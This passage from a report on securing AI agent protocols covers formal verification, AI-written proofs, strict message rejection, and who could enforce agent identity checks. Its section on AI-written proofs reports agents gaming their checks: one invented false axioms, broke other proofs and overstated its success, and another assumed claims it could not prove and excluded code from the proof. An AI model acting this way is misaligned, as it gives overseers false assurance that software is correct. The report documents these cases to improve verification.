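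| HTTPS | Not attempted |

The unfinished part is where Beurdouche and colleagues had found libraries accepting messages in the wrong order. According to the retrospective, a later project proved the security of Bert13, a TLS 1.3 implementation written in Rust.

The finished parts are widely used. Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python all include the project's cryptographic code. The project's parsers have checked the headers of every message in the network virtualization software of Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2021, and the team reports no incidents. Azure's engineers would accept at most a 2% loss of speed, and the parsers met that limit.

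Parsers are also the part that fits agent protocols best. The team proved for its TLS formats that nobody can change a message's bytes without changing how the parser reads it. In MCP, the Go SDK and a gateway in front of it could read the same message differently. If both used parsers generated from the same precise description, they should agree. But the project's tools handle binary formats, while MCP uses JSON, and replacing an existing parser is slow. At Microsoft, the team had to work out the formats of more than a hundred kinds of message from old code, then compare the old and new parsers at length to avoid breaking anything.

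A proof relies on software that may have bugs. The team found 26 bugs that could have made F* accept a false proof, though it says only very unusual programs would trigger most of them. It also found six bugs in the tool that produces the C code. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) covers nine years of HACL*, the project's main cryptographic library. The developers twice found errors in the specifications they had proved the code against. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unproved C that accompany 135,000 lines of generated code.

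Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had found a bug in the proved parts of libcrux, a newer library from his company, Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unproved code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, but four were in specifications and proofs. Bhargavan and Kobeissi may disagree partly about what to count, because a wrong constant in a specification doesn't necessarily mean a wrong constant in the running program. Still, Bhargavan counted specification errors in HACL*'s record, and a customer who reads "verified" would want to know about errors in both the specification and the program.

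In his 2025 conference slides, *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, Bhargavan estimated that proving each component by hand takes many PhD student-years, too much work to cover all of OpenSSL. He attributed 90% of that time to proving that C and assembly code use memory safely. The main MCP SDKs are written in languages that handle most memory safety automatically, so proving their login checks correct should take much less work.

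### AI-written proofs and their loopholes

AI has greatly reduced the human work that proofs require. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and prove security software in SPARK, a language designed for proofs. The software included TLS 1.3, the SSH protocol for remote logins, and a protocol for private networks. The proof tool accepted 49,280 proof obligations, and the human supervisor wrote no code or proofs for the agents' programs. For one encryption scheme, about six hours of supervision replaced roughly six weeks of a junior developer's time. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving from that single comparison.

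For the three protocols, however, the proofs show only that the programs are free of run-time errors, such as reading outside a block of memory, and not that they follow the protocol. In the SSH program, the agent swapped two of the values that go into each encryption key. Every proof obligation passed and the handshake appeared to work, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH, the standard implementation.

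Testing against other software caught this fault because it stopped the two programs from communicating. It would not have caught the MCP SDKs' missing token check, since a server without the check works perfectly with every honest client. Somebody has to state that rule before a tool can prove it. For a server *s* and a request *r*, it might read

accept(*s*, *r*) ⇒ audience(token(*r*)) = *s*

which means that the server accepts a request only if its token names that server. This is a small thing to write, and a proof of it would cover every token, including the odd formats that a test suite leaves out. A rule that servers must "sanitize" their output is far harder to put in this form, and no proof about the SDK could establish that the office manager read a prompt.

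*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes another project, in which an AI system called CryptoProver took 11.4 hours and $467 to verify a library that Signal uses. The original developers had needed three people for five months. CryptoProver had an advantage because it started from the library's stated contracts and a fixed set of trusted facts, but it also verified a second library that nobody had verified before.

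An early version of CryptoProver reported success on 97.1% of the work. An audit found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms the agent had made up, ten of them false, and that five others broke proofs elsewhere. The agent's instructions had forbidden both. Software enforced only one rule, against changing the specification under proof, and that rule held through all 451 rounds. The team then added automatic checks for the other rules. Philipp had a similar experience with an agent that told the proof tool to assume claims it couldn't prove, and later excluded code from the proof altogether.

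Even a valid proof can miss errors if it covers too little of the software's behavior. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a test program that opens a file-like object, reads from it once and closes it. A tool proved that this program never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes. The library being tested still had a memory error, which appears only when a program reads again from a later position. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) warns that AI agents can produce convincing evidence for incorrect software as easily as for correct software, and concludes that people should now concentrate on the specifications.

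Verification finds real bugs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that researchers verifying parts of Microsoft's cryptographic library found a routine that could return wrong bytes when a program called it several times. Microsoft's developers found the same bug independently by comparing outputs, which takes much less effort. None of these projects covered an MCP or A2A library. Given the effort verification takes, the login code in the two big MCP SDKs would be a good place to start.

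### Refusing malformed messages

For decades, internet developers followed the robustness principle, usually summarized as being strict when sending and tolerant when receiving. It helped early programs work together despite imperfect specifications. In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue that the principle does harm over time if programs silently accept faulty messages.

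Error handling in a protocol can settle into two stable situations. If most programs reject errors, a developer who makes one finds out at once and has to fix it before the product can work. If most programs tolerate errors, the faulty product sells, other developers have to tolerate it too, and the error becomes part of the protocol in practice. The second situation arose in TLS, where some servers closed the connection if a client's hello ended with an empty extension. The hello was valid, but so many servers had the bug that client developers had to avoid ending it that way.

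On this view, the test that matters for an implementation is whether it works with the programs already in use, whatever the official conformance suite checks. Thomson and Schinazi therefore want early implementations to be the strictest, since later developers will copy whatever they accept. MCP is still young enough for this advice to be useful. The public servers that Sun and colleagues probed for *MCPGuard* already accept malformed web addresses. Adding a format check to the SDKs would break few products now, but probably more with each year of delay.

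However, strictness can break things for people who did nothing wrong. BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routing information, once required a router to reset its session with a neighbour after receiving an invalid update. But routers pass on some information without checking it, so the neighbour may not have introduced the error. Few implementations followed the reset rule. In 2015 a new standard replaced it with precise, milder rules that matched what many operators already did, such as dropping only the affected route.

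This account comes from Thomson and Schinazi, who limit their advice to software that can be updated. They also warn that excluding programs can split a protocol's users into groups that no longer work together. The Internet Architecture Board published the document, but its approval wasn't unanimous because some people doubted that the advice applied so broadly.

A2A faces much the same choice as BGP. If the freelancer's agent returns a malformed artifact, the agency's agent should reject that artifact and report why, rather than cut off the freelancer and lose the sound translations too. Security checks need to be stricter, because a server that accepts a slightly wrong token gives access to the data it protects. Removing an option from a protocol, as TLS 1.3 did with old key exchanges, also means developers don't have to decide whether to use it. None of these measures stops well-formed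 messages with a harmful purpose, such as the valid A2A messages in Lotfi and colleagues' attacks.

### When a large recipient refuses

One strict program achieves little if its competitors accept everything, but strictness spreads faster when a party that others can't avoid requires it. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail began in February 2024 to require anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate them, so that recipients can check which domain a message came from. The authentication methods already existed. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* explains that many bulk senders hadn't secured their systems properly, which made it easy for attackers to hide among them.

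The effect was large. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google figures showing a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, or 265 billion fewer in 2024. The number of senders following Google's recommended practices rose by half. Valimail sells email authentication, and because there was no comparison group, some of the fall may have other causes. Spammers can also authenticate their own domains. But it's hard to see what else would have changed so many senders within a year, and Google didn't step up rejections of noncompliant senders until November 2025.

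Two smaller cases support the same conclusion. Clients mostly handled the state value correctly with the four OAuth providers that required it. Thomson and Schinazi say HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol, improved security by giving programs a specific error for refusing connections with weak encryption.

### Who could refuse an agent?

Several parties stand where Gmail stood, though each can see only some of the faults:

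| Party | What it could refuse | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Host application | A login reply without the issuer's name, or a changed tool description | Whether the server accepts other services' tokens |
| Registry | A server that fails a negative test before listing | How each company configures its own copy |
| Cloud platform | A public server that handles private data with login switched off | Servers that run elsewhere |
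| Large buyer | A host that can't show its approval prompts working | Changes after the purchase, unless the contract covers them |

Hosts have the most direct power over safety, but most of the open-source hosts that Yao and colleagues examined don't ask for approval by default. MCP's official registry evidently doesn't require confirmation steps, since most of the destructive tools it lists lack one. The MCP project denies its top rank to SDKs that fail conformance tests, but developers can still use lower-ranked SDKs.

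As buyers, governments could have the kind of influence that Gmail has over email senders, but the US government isn't ready to use it on agent identity. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), US official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies still had no unified system for identifying agents. Without one, agencies will struggle to turn away agents that don't identify themselves.

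The US standards institute NIST is publishing a series of blog posts on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, argued for a strong identity foundation, and the second post, Booth's (2026) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed in October. In September, NIST (2026) finished guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse, which are relevant to every MCP login. Blog posts and guidelines don't oblige anyone to change a product, but buyers can use their wording in contracts. At the IETF, the July draft by Würtele and colleagues would go further by making checks mandatory for clients that connect to many tools, but OAuth providers had used its draft status as a reason to wait.

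The Agentic AI Foundation may be better placed to set a date. According to Noqta (2026), it operates under the Linux Foundation and is backed by OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. These companies make host applications or run cloud platforms, so they could enforce what the foundation agrees. They also compete for users, and a host that refuses half the available servers will look worse than one that connects to everything. A shared deadline would reduce that disadvantage. The deadline could first apply to a narrow rule, such as rejecting login replies that omit the issuer's name.
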